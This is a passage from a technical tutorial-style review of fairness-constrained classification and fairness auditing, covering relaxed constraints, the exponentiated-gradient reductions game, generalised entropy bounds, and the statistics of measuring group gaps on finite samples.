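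In their experiments, Donini and colleagues set ε = 0 and compared the constrained SVM with two unconstrained ones. They tuned one unconstrained SVM for accuracy alone. For the other two SVMs, they shortlisted the settings with at least 90% of the best accuracy and picked the one with the smallest gap in true positive rates. The table gives test accuracy and this gap for the non-linear versions, with group membership among the features.

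| Dataset | SVM tuned for accuracy | SVM tuned for a small gap | Constrained SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 79%, gap 0.14 | 78%, gap 0.13 | 79%, gap 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 76%, gap 0.18 | 73%, gap 0.14 | 73%, gap 0.05 |
| Adult | 84%, gap 0.18 | 82%, gap 0.14 | 81%, gap 0.01 |
| German credit | 74%, gap 0.12 | 74%, gap 0.10 | 73%, gap 0.05 |
| Drug use | 82%, gap 0.45 | 81%, gap 0.38 | 80%, gap 0.07 |

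Tuning alone closes little of the gap, while the constraint closes most of it and lowers accuracy by at most three points. Donini and colleagues chose datasets on which an ordinary SVM had a sizeable gap, so the table shows how the method performs when there is a gap to reduce.

### When the substitute holds and the real constraint fails

In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) argue that results like these are unreliable. One objection is that the linear constraint ignores the intercept, the constant added to everyone's score. Adding 1 to all eight scores in the example above leaves the two averages equal, so the value of the relaxed constraint doesn't change. But the bank now accepts 75% of group a's creditworthy applicants and all of group b's, so it favours group b instead of group a.

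They also point out that Δ̂ has little practical use. It is itself non-convex, so the training procedure cannot keep it small. Donini and colleagues compute it only once they have a classifier, when they could calculate the real gap directly.

Flexible classifiers are a particular problem. A flexible model can balance the average scores by changing the scores of a few people a great deal, which satisfies the constraint and leaves almost every decision as it was. Lohaus and colleagues tested this on demographic parity, with Donini and colleagues' relaxation set to zero and all settings tuned for accuracy. These are averages over ten runs, measured on test data. (An rbf kernel allows very flexible boundaries.)

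| Dataset and kernel | Relaxed gap, without → with constraint | Real gap, without → with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, linear | 0.59 → 0.03 | 0.17 → 0.03 |
| CelebA (celebrity photos), linear | 0.51 → 0.02 | 0.25 → 0.22 |
| Adult, rbf | 0.52 → 0.08 | 0.21 → 0.21 |
| Communities and Crime, rbf | 2.64 → 0.42 | 0.67 → 0.45 |

The first row is a success. In the second and third, the relaxed gap nearly vanishes and the real one hardly moves.

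Differences in tuning partly explain the conflict with Donini and colleagues' results. When Lohaus and colleagues switched to the tuning procedure that favours small gaps, the relaxed methods became about as fair as the best alternatives on most datasets, though they still failed on CelebA with a linear kernel. So the constraint works fairly well together with that tuning, but neither is reliable alone. Lohaus and colleagues object that it is then unclear whether the constraint or the tuning produced the fairness. For a bank that only wants a compliant rule, it is more important to measure the real gap before using the classifier.

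SearchFair measures the gap on the sample during training. It minimises a convex loss plus λ times a convex stand-in for the signed gap, which is positive when the classifier favours one group and negative when it favours the other. Under mild conditions, the population gap provably changes continuously with λ. If the classifier trained with λ = 0 favours one group and the one trained with λ = 1 favours the other, some value in between gives a population gap of zero. SearchFair looks for that value with a binary search on the sample gap. With an rbf kernel on CelebA, it reduced the gap from 0.20 to 0.01 and raised the error from 15% to 17%. On Adult it also reached 0.01, but with an error of 24%, no better than giving everyone the same answer.

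### A game over randomised classifiers

The second route keeps the original constraint and uses a randomised classifier Q, which draws one rule from a probability distribution before each decision. Its error and each group's acceptance rate are therefore averages of the individual rules' figures, weighted by the rules' probabilities. In the lending example, the best single rule at γ = 0.10 was Rule 2, with an error of 14%. If the bank instead uses Rule 1 with probability 4/9 and Rule 3 with probability 5/9, it accepts 65% of group a and 55% of group b, which also meets the bound, and the error falls to 12.8%.

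To find such mixtures, Agarwal and colleagues set up a game. For a single constraint, the stakes are

L(Q, λ) = R_S(Q) + λ(U_S(Q) − γ).

One player, the learner, chooses Q to minimise L. The other chooses a multiplier λ between 0 and a ceiling B to maximise L, so it raises λ when Q breaks the bound and lowers it when Q is strictly within the bound. Because L is linear in both choices, the game has an equilibrium at which neither player gains by changing its choice alone. In the lending example, the equilibrium is at λ = 0.28, where Rules 1 and 3 give the same L, and the learner mixes them in the proportions above.

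The algorithm, called exponentiated gradient, plays the game repeatedly, with one multiplier for each constraint:

1. It sets the multipliers from a running total of past violations. Constraints that earlier classifiers broke get exponentially more weight, and the multipliers never add up to more than B.
2. The learner finds the single classifier that minimises L for those multipliers.
3. The algorithm adds that classifier's violations to the running totals.
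4. It averages all the classifiers so far, giving each round equal probability, and stops once neither player could gain more than ν by switching.

Step 2 is the "reduction" in the paper's title, because it turns fair classification into ordinary classification in which some mistakes count more than others. Suppose λ = 0.1, the two groups are of equal size, and the current rules favour group a. Accepting someone from group a then adds 0.2 of a mistake to the total, and accepting someone from group b subtracts 0.2. A rule that could use each person's group and chance of repaying would accept members of group a whose chance is above 60% and members of group b whose chance is above 40%. The rule doesn't need group as an input, however, because these adjustments apply only to the training examples.

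Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can carry out this step, but minimising weighted errors exactly is still hard. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which rely on their own smooth losses. Unlike the first route, this one counts the actual decisions in step 3, so the multiplier rises if a classifier balances scores but not decisions.

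Apart from sampling error, the final mixture has an error within 2ν of the best possible and exceeds each bound by at most (1+2ν)/B. To see why the excess is limited, suppose the mixture exceeds a bound by v. The second player could then set λ = B, which would add a penalty of Bv to the learner's loss. Near equilibrium, that penalty is at most the accuracy the learner gains by exceeding the bound, plus 2ν, and the gain in accuracy is at most 1. The figure of 1 is very pessimistic. If meeting the bound lowers accuracy by only five percentage points, the same argument limits the excess to (0.05+2ν)/B.

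Agarwal and colleagues also bound the number of rounds. For demographic parity with two groups, the algorithm needs at most 16B² ln 5/ν² rounds, or about 410 million for B = 20 and ν = 0.005. It usually stops before reaching this bound, because the test in step 4 ends it as soon as its classifiers are good enough.

They tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, Law School (predicting who passes the bar exam) and the Dutch census (predicting who has a prestigious job), with a quarter of each dataset held back for testing. It matched or beat three older methods, and it could remove much of the disparity for a small increase in error on every dataset except the Dutch census, where the relative increase was largest.

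One of those older methods leaves the trained classifier alone and adjusts its decisions afterwards, using different cut-offs for each group. It brought the gaps to about zero, sometimes with more errors than the game made at a similar gap. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) shows how to do this when equalised odds need only hold within a tolerance. Once the scores are fixed, each group has a convex region of achievable true and false positive rates, and choosing one point in each region is a small linear programme that can be solved exactly. The tolerance lets each group's point stay closer to its own optimum. However, the bank must know each applicant's group when it decides, which the law may not allow.

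Randomising can also give two identical applicants different answers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version of their method, which tries a grid of multipliers and keeps the single classifier with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Its test results closely matched the full method's. The grid has one dimension with two groups and demographic parity, but six with four groups and equalised odds, which makes it too large to search.

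*Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) uses multipliers similarly for neural networks. This lowered the measured disparity early in training on the Adult, Default and Bank datasets, with little loss of accuracy on Bank.

### Hedge for the generalised entropy index

Jin and colleagues adapt the game to generalised entropy. They have one constraint, so the second player, whom they call Nature, needs only two options, λ = 0 and λ = λmax. Nature chooses between them with Hedge, an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire that shifts weight towards options that have done well. Both options start with a weight of 1, and each round goes as follows:

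1. Nature draws 0 or λmax with probabilities proportional to the two weights.
2. The learner picks the classifier h that minimises R_S(h) + λ(I_α(h) − γ) for the λ that Nature drew.
3. Nature multiplies each option's weight by (1+κ)^l, where l is what that option would have earned against h, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The rescaling divides by A = 1 + λmax(γ + I_max), where I_max is an upper limit on the index. κ is ν/2A. After T = 4A² ln 2/ν² rounds, the algorithm outputs a mixture that gives each round's classifier equal probability. Jin and colleagues state the same kind of guarantee as before, that the mixture's error is within 2ν of the best and its index is at most γ + (1+2ν)/λmax.

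The printed algorithm does not achieve the first half of this guarantee. The learner responds only to λ = 0 or λ = λmax, so unless there are ties, it returns one of the same two classifiers in every round, and the output can only be a mixture of those two. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, the multiplier also takes intermediate values, so the learner can return classifiers between these extremes. Suppose Rule 2 in the lending example had an error of 11% instead of 14%, which would make it the best choice at γ = 0.10. Applied to the acceptance gap with λmax = 20, the printed steps would still mix Rules 1 and 3, for an error of 12.8%. With ν = 0.005, the error should be at most 12% under the guarantee. Having the learner respond to Nature's average λ would fix this.

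The second half of the guarantee has a different weakness, which is that its slack can be larger than the index being constrained. Jin and colleagues use λmax = 20 and ν = 0.005, so the slack is 1.01/20, or about 0.05. The three lending rules have index values between only 0.02 and 0.035 at α = 1 or 2 (with a = 5 and c = 8). With γ = 0.03 and α = 1, the guarantee allows an index of 0.08. A rule that makes twice as many mistakes of each kind as Rule 3, and so is wrong about 30% of applicants, has an index of 0.07 and would be allowed. The actual excess should be far smaller when meeting the constraint reduces accuracy only slightly, as in the argument above, but the theorem alone does not show that the bound has any effect.

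Raising λmax shrinks the slack but lengthens the run. For α = 1, a = 5 and c = 8, the formula for I_max gives 6.35, A is about 128, and T is about 1.8 billion rounds. Reducing the slack to 0.003 would take about 500 billion rounds. Jin and colleagues almost certainly used far fewer rounds than the theorem requires. They report that producing all the graphs for one α took about ten minutes, and those graphs cover many values of γ and three of c. Completing just one run of 1.8 billion rounds in that time would require three million rounds a second. Their close-up charts show the first 5,500 rounds.

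Most of the 1.8 billion comes from a loose estimate. With benefits of 3, 8 and 13, the index at α = 1 is at most 0.26, which it reaches when every decision is wrong and about 27% of people are false positives. Using 0.26 in place of 6.35 cuts T to about 5 million at γ = 0.03, with the same guarantee.

### What the index means for a randomised classifier

The acceptance rate of a randomised classifier is the average of the rates of the classifiers it mixes. Generalised entropy does not average in this way, so its value for a randomised classifier depends on how it is defined. Jin and colleagues compute it for each classifier and average the results, which keeps the problem linear, but other definitions are also reasonable.

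Suppose two applicants both deserve a loan, and two equally likely classifiers each accept a different one and refuse the other. With a = 1, c = 2 and α = 2, the benefits under either classifier are 2 for the accepted applicant and 1 for the refused one, which gives an index of 0.056. Jin and colleagues' version averages the index over the two classifiers, so it is also 0.056. But each applicant has the same chance of a loan and an average benefit of 1.5, so the index of the average benefits is 0. If both classifiers instead accept the same applicant, the index of the average benefits rises to 0.056, while Jin and colleagues' version doesn't change.

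Which version is better depends on whether fairness concerns people's chances or what they end up with. An applicant rejected by a fair coin toss may still feel unfairly treated, which favours counting outcomes. But the averaged index doesn't quite measure outcomes either. If the bank draws a new classifier for each applicant, applicants face different rules, and the index leaves out the inequality that the differences between those rules add.

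Suppose the bank uses Rule 1 half the time and accepts everyone the other half, with a = 5, c = 8 and α = 2. The two index values are 0.020 and 0.030, which average 0.025. Across all applicants, 18.75% are false positives and 3.75% are false negatives, which gives an index of 0.033. The bank therefore meets a bound of γ = 0.03 under Jin and colleagues' definition, which uses the average, even though the index for the population that receives the decisions exceeds it. If applicants are grouped by the rule they faced, the index can be split into within-group and between-group parts, and averaging leaves out the between-group part. That part is the whole discrepancy at α = 0. At other values of α, the weights on the within-group parts also differ from those used in the average.

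### Experiments with the entropy constraint

Jin and colleagues ran their algorithm on the same four datasets as Agarwal and colleagues, using 70% of each for training and 30% for testing. They first trained an ordinary logistic regression, which estimates each person's probability of having the label 1. Their hypothesis class was 201 cut-offs on that probability, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005. They fixed a at 5, varied c between 8 and 10, and ran each randomised classifier 10,000 times on the test data.

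As expected, loosening the bound lowered the test error and raised the test index. The trade-off was steepest at α = 0, where refusing a good applicant counts most. At α = 0, strict bounds raised the error noticeably more with c = 8 than with larger values of c. This difference disappeared at α = 2.

Tightening the bound widened the difference between men's and women's false negative rates on Adult but narrowed the difference between white and black defendants on COMPAS. The between-group part V moved the same way in each case and was always a tiny share of the total. In all four datasets, the classifiers favoured the group that the paper labels the majority, whatever the bound.

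This inconsistency is unsurprising because all 201 classifiers rank people in the same order and apply one cut-off to everybody. The bound can therefore only make the bank more or less generous overall, and how that changes a group gap depends on how many people from each group have scores near the cut-off.

We also learn little about the algorithm from the experiments. With 201 candidates and one constraint, a small linear programme finds the best mixture exactly, and that mixture never needs more than two cut-offs. If the code follows the printed steps, the two cut-offs in the mixture don't depend on γ, because γ does not affect which classifier minimises R_S + λI_α. Each trade-off curve would then show the same two cut-offs mixed in different proportions.

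### Methods from 2026

Most of this work assumes a yes-or-no decision. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive the best possible classifier under a group constraint for any number of outcomes. It computes an adjusted score for each outcome and picks the highest, randomising only to break ties. For demographic parity, the score of outcome i is

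P(y = i | x) + Σ_a λ_{i,a} (1 − P(group a | x)/P(group a)).

The correction depends on the probability of group membership given an applicant's features, so the classifier doesn't need the group itself as an input. If a group makes up half the population and an applicant's features give a 0.8 probability of membership, that group's term is −0.6λ.

Zhang and colleagues address part of the complaint about convex substitutes by constructing a smooth loss whose minimiser, for any fixed multipliers, makes the same decisions as the minimiser of the original counting problem. They then update the multipliers using the constraint itself, as in the reductions approach. The equivalence assumes a model flexible enough to represent the ideal scores, which a real network only approximates, and the slack of the form (1+2ν)/B remains. They also give a version that adjusts a trained model by solving a convex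 problem in the multipliers alone. On Adult and three datasets with four or more outcomes, both versions generally gave better trade-offs than competing methods. Combining the two versions usually gave results between those of each version alone.

*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) adds a fairness constraint to boosting, which builds a classifier out of many crude rules and at each round gives more weight to the examples it has been getting wrong. Before each new rule is trained, the method moves the weights to the nearest set in which the two groups' positive examples have nearly equal total weight. Asiaee and Aryan say that this constrains the training weights and guarantees nothing about the final decisions. They prove that the training error falls exponentially as long as each rule's edge, its advantage over guessing, exceeds a "fairness cost" that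 measures how far the weights moved. In the run they examine most closely, on the Adult dataset, the average edge was 0.133 and the average fairness cost was 0.326, so the condition must have failed in at least one round and the theorem guarantees nothing for that run.

The method still narrowed the gap in true positive rates on Adult from 0.185 to 0.029, while accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.4%. On COMPAS the gap fell only from 0.188 to 0.169. Asiaee and Aryan also ran exponentiated gradient, which reached a gap of exactly zero on Adult and German credit, with accuracies of 76.1% and 70.0%. Lohaus and colleagues report about the same accuracies for a classifier that gives everybody the same answer, so the algorithm had probably collapsed to that. Agarwal and colleagues removed most of the disparity on Adult with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the base classifiers or the settings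 caused the problem in this comparison. A measured gap of zero is therefore a reason to check whether the classifier still distinguishes between applicants.

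## How accurate is the sample index for one fixed classifier?

If the bank fixed the classifier before seeing the sample, Hoeffding's inequality directly gives a margin for its error rate. Finding the margin for a group gap takes one more step, because the gap compares averages over two different sets of people.

The measured gap is within 0.05 of the true gap if each group's measured acceptance rate is within 0.025 of its true rate. For both to hold with 95% confidence, each may fail with probability 0.025. Setting 2exp(−2n × 0.025²) equal to 0.025 and solving for n gives

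n = ln(80) / (2 × 0.025²) ≈ 3,506 people in each group.

This is a safe figure but a wasteful one, because it allows for both rates being off by the full 0.025 in opposite directions. McDiarmid's inequality does better. It covers any quantity computed from independent records, as long as no single record can change it much. If changing record i moves the quantity by at most qᵢ, the probability that the quantity differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2ε²/Σqᵢ²). For an average of n decisions, each qᵢ is 1/n and the result is Hoeffding's inequality again. For the gap between groups of n_a and n_b people, it gives a margin of

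√[½ (1/n_a + 1/n_b) ln(2/δ)],

which needs 1,476 people in each group for the same 0.05. Both inequalities hold for every sample size. If the bank accepts the usual approximation by a normal distribution, about 770 people in each group are enough when the acceptance rates are near 50%, and fewer when they are close to 0 or 100%.

### The smallest relevant group sets the accuracy

The margin depends on 1/n_a + 1/n_b, so the size of the smaller group matters most. With 10,000 applicants split equally, the margin is 2.7 percentage points. If only 100 of the 10,000 belong to group b, it is 13.6 points, and adding a million applicants to group a would leave it at 13.6.

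For equal opportunity, the relevant group is smaller still, because only the creditworthy members count. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, simulated a population in which one group makes up 20% of people, 20% of each group have the positive label, and the true positive rates are 95% and 90%. To measure the 0.05 gap to within 0.01 with 95% probability, they needed at least 96,000 labelled people, of whom only about 3,840 are positives in the smaller group. The normal approximation gives about 98,000 if the smaller group has the 90% rate. The McDiarmid margin would require about 576,000, because it does not account for the fact that rates near 90% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50%.

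The datasets in fairness experiments are much smaller. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the test sets ranged from 40 to 13,730 people. When they drew 50 to 200 labelled people at a time from four of these datasets, the estimated gap in true positive rates was often two or three times the real one, and a sizeable share of the estimates had the gap in the wrong direction.

A group below a certain size can't provide convincing evidence of unequal treatment, however badly the classifier treats it. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates these "resolution limits" at the 5% significance level. If a classifier refuses 30% of people overall, it must refuse at least 6 of a group of 10 before the difference is significant. If it refuses 50% overall, it must refuse at least 9 of the 10. If it refuses 90% overall, the difference is significant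 only if the group has at least 35 members and all of them are refused.

### Measured gaps are too large on average

Small samples also bias the measured gap upward. Suppose a classifier accepts exactly half of each group in the population, so the true gap is zero, and the bank measures the gap on 100 people from each group. The two sample acceptance rates will rarely be equal. The signed differences between them average zero, but the gap is an absolute value, so positive and negative differences don't cancel. The expected measured gap is 0.056, and the measured gap would exceed a limit of 0.05 in 44% of samples.

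The bias shrinks as the true gap grows, since the sample then seldom gets the direction wrong. These are the expected measured gaps when the two acceptance rates lie symmetrically around 50%:

| True gap | 100 people per group | 1,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 0.018 |
| 0.05 | 0.070 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.100 |

The margins above still hold despite this bias. The measured absolute gap is never further from its true value than the measured signed gap is from its own, so any margin for the signed gap also covers the absolute gap. The bias matters when someone treats the measured absolute gap as a best guess, or compares it with a limit without allowing for the margin.

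Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in all six summaries of group differences they examined, including the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated groups and a generalised entropy index computed across groups. They warn that an exaggerated gap may lead a developer to impose a fairness constraint the model did not need, making it somewhat less accurate.

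Their remedy starts from the variance of a rate across groups, because its bias has a simple formula. On average, the variance measured on a sample equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' rates. For a group of n people with measured rate Y, one can estimate that sampling variance as Y(1−Y)/n and subtract it. With two groups, the variance is half the squared gap, so the correction amounts to

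corrected squared gap = (measured gap)² − Y_a(1−Y_a)/n_a − Y_b(1−Y_b)/n_b.

If the bank measures acceptance rates of 55% and 45% on 100 people in each group, the corrected squared gap is 0.0100 − 0.00495 = 0.00505, and its square root is 0.071 instead of 0.10. A measured gap below about 0.07 would give a negative result. Lum and colleagues set negative results to zero because a variance can't be negative, though this brings back a little of the bias.

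It is hard to put a confidence interval around the corrected figure because the usual method, the bootstrap, adds noise of its own. It draws many new samples from the original one, with replacement, and recomputes the estimate each time. The original sample is already noisy, so the correction has to remove about twice as much noise. Lum and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. In half the scenarios, the model was 80% accurate for every group, and in the others its accuracy ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. The table shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

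| Scenario | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. For a model trained on the Adult income data, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in true positive rates between racial groups and between age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or roughly 15 people. An interval that includes zero means that these data can't establish a difference, though the rates may still be unequal.

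For a single gap between two groups, the bank can more simply compute an interval for the signed gap, whose sample estimate has no such bias, and then take absolute values. If the signed gap lies between −0.04 and 0.24, the absolute gap lies between 0 and 0.24.

### Comparing two classifiers

A bank that replaces its classifier may compare the measured gaps to see whether the gap has narrowed, but the biases in the two measurements may not cancel. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, give an example with 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other. The old model has a rate of 50% in both groups, and the new one has 55% in the smaller group and 50% in the larger, so the true gap rises by 5 percentage points. The old model's true gap is zero, but its measured gap averages 1.99 points. The new model's measured gap has a bias of only 0.04 points, so the measured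 gap rises by only 3.05 points on average.

Averaging over ten reporting periods makes this worse in one respect, because the spread of the estimates falls to about 32% of its single-period value but they now cluster around 3.05 instead of 5. In 2,000 simulated audits, the percentile bootstrap interval contained the true change only 12% of the time. Still, no audit got the direction of the change wrong. With half a percentage point as the smallest change that matters, 58% of the audits correctly concluded that the gap had grown, and the rest were inconclusive.

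Ceross and Zhu found a problem with the direction of the percentile interval in a simulation where one subgroup's data drifted over time. They compared it with the "basic" interval, which reflects the same endpoints around the estimate, so the two use the same data and have exactly the same width.

| 2,000 audits of true positive rates | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |
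| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 |

In thirteen of its mistakes, the basic interval wrongly indicated that the gap had shrunk. An auditor who prefers the method that gives definite answers more often would choose the basic interval, but about one in ten of its definite answers was wrong. A very cautious method, which combines separate intervals for each rate, produced intervals that always contained the true value in the three controlled settings with tabulated results, but it never reached a conclusion.

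### Zero is usually the wrong thing to test

Ferrara and colleagues object to the common practice of comparing a measured gap with a fixed threshold, since it treats a group of ten like a group of ten thousand. They prove that for large samples the signed acceptance gap is approximately normal, which gives the 95% interval

measured gap ± 1.96 √[Y_a(1−Y_a)/n_a + Y_b(1−Y_b)/n_b].

(Their formula uses a matrix but reduces to this one.) If the bank had fixed Rule 2 of the lending example in advance, its measured gap of 0.10 with 500 people per group would have a margin of error of 0.06, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16. If any of the four counts (accepted or refused, inside or outside the group) is below 30, they use a Bayesian interval instead. They start from a flat prior over the four proportions, update it with the counts, and take the middle 95% of the resulting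 posterior distribution of the gap.

They then define a violation as a gap significantly different from zero. This adapts to group size, but with 50,000 people in each group, a harmless true gap of 0.01 will usually count as a violation. A measured gap of 0.10 will not count if each group has only 100 people, even though the confidence interval extends to 0.24. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) similarly certifies a model if zero lies inside the confidence intervals, so a small enough sample can certify almost any model. Its separate procedure for flagging individual groups is better suited to a bound, because it tests whether each group's disparity exceeds a tolerance chosen beforehand.

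*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) starts from this distinction between disparities that are statistically detectable and those that are unacceptable in practice. It tests whether a gap in a direction chosen in advance exceeds an allowed amount. For a bank with γ = 0.05, it then matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. An auditor proving a violation needs the whole interval to lie beyond 0.05, while a bank proving compliance needs it to lie within 0.05 of zero. If the bank measures a gap of 0.02 with acceptance rates near 50%, proving compliance takes about 2,100 people per group. Some training methods release a classifier only if it passes such a test on held-out data.

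### Getting more out of few labels

Labels are often scarce, because the bank can score any number of applicants today but learns who repays only years later. Ji and colleagues use the unlabelled people as well as the labelled ones. From the labelled people they learn, separately for each group, how to convert the model's scores into realistic probabilities of the positive label. They then use those probabilities in place of the missing labels, and include the uncertainty about the conversion in the final estimate of the gap.

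With few labels, the improvement is large. The figures below are average errors, in percentage points, for a small neural network.

| Gap being estimated | Labels | Simple counting | Bayesian, labels only | With unlabelled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, COMPAS by race | 10 | 31.5 | 21.0 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy, COMPAS by race | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| True positive rate, Adult by gender | 200 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 4.3 |

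If the conversion has the wrong shape, it introduces an error that more labels remove only slowly. For a naive Bayes classifier on Adult, the method's error in estimating the true positive rate gap between men and women fell only from 11.7 to 11.5 points when the number of labels rose from 40 to 200, while the labels-only method's error fell from 21.1 to 13.4. Ji and colleagues report that their intervals become overconfident as the number of labels grows. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled people come from the same population, which is often untrue of lending records.

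### A theorem for generalised entropy

For the generalised entropy index, Jin and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same general form. With r = c/a and c − a ≥ 1, the following holds with probability at least 1−δ:

|true index − sample index| ≤ ψ_α √(ln(4/δ) / 2n).

The constant ψ_α depends on the benefits and on α:

- ψ₀ = 2/(r−1) + ln(1 + 2/(r−1))
- ψ₁ = 4/(r−1) + 4r ln(ar + a)/(r−1)²
- for 0 < α < 1: ψ_α = [2/((1−α)(r−1))] × [((r+1)/(r−1))^α + 1]
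- for α > 1: ψ_α = [4r/((α−1)(r−1)²)] × ((r+1)/(r−1))^(α−1)

They word the theorem as covering every classifier in the class at once, but the proof deals with one classifier fixed in advance.

The proof is easiest to follow for α = 1. The example here uses a = 5 and c = 8, so the benefits are 3, 8 and 13. It also uses δ = 0.05 and n = 30,000, which is close to the number of training records in the Adult experiments.

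1. *Split the index into averages.* Let m be the expected benefit and t the expected value of b ln b. The true index is then t/m − ln m, and the sample index is the same expression with sample averages m̂ and t̂.
2. *Bound each average.* Changing one person's record moves m̂ by at most 10/n, and t̂ by at most (13 ln 13 − 3 ln 3)/n, or about 30/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, with a failure probability of δ/2 for each, m̂ is within 0.085 of m and t̂ is within 0.257 of t.
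3. *Control the division.* Adding and subtracting a term shows that t̂/m̂ differs from t/m by at most |m̂ − m| × t/(m m̂) + |t̂ − t|/m̂. Every benefit is at least c − a = 3, so neither m nor m̂ can be below 3, and t is at most 13 ln 13, about 33.3. The two terms are then at most 0.317 and 0.086.
4. *Add the logarithm.* ln m̂ and ln m differ by at most |m̂ − m|/3, or 0.028.

The total is 0.43, or 0.45 after the rounding that simplifies the formula for ψ₁. For α = 0, the index is ln m minus the average of ln b, so there is no ratio to control and the constant is far smaller. For other values of α, the proof follows the same steps with b^α in place of b ln b.

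### The guarantee in numbers

The table shows the theorem's bounds alongside Rule 3's index, assuming Rule 3 had the same error fractions (5% false positives and 10% false negatives) in a sample of 30,000.

| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 3's index | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| Theorem's margin | 0.041 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Largest value the index can take | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Approximate 95% margin (delta method) | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |

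At α = 1 and α = 2, the margin exceeds the largest value the index can take with these benefits, so the theorem rules nothing out. At α = 0, the theorem excludes some values but still allows Rule 3's true index to be almost zero or twice the measured figure.

The last row comes from the delta method, which uses a linear approximation to the index. For α = 1, each additional false positive among n people raises Rule 3's index by about 0.167/n, and each additional false negative by about 0.267/n. The sampling error of the index is therefore close to that of an average in which each false positive counts as 0.167, each false negative as 0.267 and each correct decision as 0. These values have a standard deviation of 0.086, so the standard error is 0.086/√30,000, or about 0.0005. The theorem's margin is about 460 times the delta method's.

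Most of the excess arises at step 3. The proof has to cover classifiers whose average benefit is as low as 3, which would mean refusing every applicant when all of them would repay. Rule 3's average benefit is 7.75, and using its actual averages in the same steps would cut the total from 0.43 to about 0.07. Much of the rest has two sources. McDiarmid's inequality is based on how far a benefit could move, and doesn't use the fact that 85% of people have a benefit of exactly 8. The proof also adds up the errors in m̂ and t̂, which largely offset each other.

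The index depends only on the fractions of false positives and false negatives, so we can bound its sampling error without approximation. By Hoeffding's inequality, both fractions are within 0.0085 of their true values with 95% confidence. Recomputing the index at the extremes of that range changes it by about 0.004 for each of the three values of α. This margin is about four times the delta method's, but small enough to distinguish Rule 3 from a classifier with twice as many errors.

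### What α and r do

The numbers in the table do not support the advice of Jin and colleagues to prefer a small α in practice. They conclude from their constants that a large α may leave a big difference between true and measured fairness, but the approximate margin is slightly smaller at α = 2 than at α = 0, and it is about 3% of the index in all three cases. The bound does grow with α, but unevenly. It is 1.35 at α = 0.9, falls to 0.45 at α = 1 and rises to 1.76 at α = 1.1. The index itself changes smoothly over that range, and the jumps come from the factor 1/|1−α| in the constants.

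They also recommend a large r, within limits. Raising c from 8 to 10 reduces the margin at α = 0 from 0.041 to 0.026, but it also reduces Rule 3's index from 0.042 to 0.024, so the guarantee gets slightly worse relative to the index. For large r, the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r and the index in proportion to 1/r², so increasing r eventually makes the guarantee worse relative to the index at every α.

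The α = 1 constant includes the term ln(ar + a), the logarithm of the largest benefit, so the margin changes when all the benefits are multiplied by the same number. For benefits of 3, 8 and 13, the margin is 0.45. It falls to 0.28 if they are scaled down until the smallest is 1, the least the theorem permits, and rises to 1.15 if they are multiplied by 100, as if converted from dollars to cents. Rescaling changes neither the classifier's decisions nor the index, so this dependence must be an artefact of the proof, which bounds b ln b and b separately even though the effect of scale cancels between them.

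Jin and colleagues suspected that accurate classifiers have smaller deviations, and they proved a second theorem in which the margin depends on the measured error rate. This theorem applies to a whole class of classifiers, and its margin includes the VC dimension. For classifiers that apply a cut-off to a score, with Rule 3's error of 15% and the same 30,000 records, the margins are 0.12, 0.38 and 0.23 for α = 0, 1 and 2. They are smaller than the first theorem's margins at α = 1 and 2, but still several times the index.

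All these margins shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which is the correct rate for a fixed classifier, so the amount of data needed for a given margin depends on the constants. To measure Rule 3's index at α = 1 to within 0.005, the bank would need about 1,100 records by the delta method, 17,000 by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the two error fractions, and 240 million by the theorem.

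## Does the match survive when the classifier was chosen on the same sample?

The margins for a fixed classifier stop being valid once the bank has used the sample to choose the classifier. Suppose the bank has records on 100 people from each group and tries out several rules. Unknown to the bank, every rule accepts 55% of group a and 45% of group b in the population, so all of them have a true gap of 0.10. If the rules rely on unrelated features, their sampling errors are independent, and the bank can expect these results:

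| Rules tried | Smallest measured gap, on average | Chance that at least one measured gap is 0.05 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.037 | 76% |
| 20 | 0.011 | 99.7% |
| 100 | 0.001 | almost 100% |

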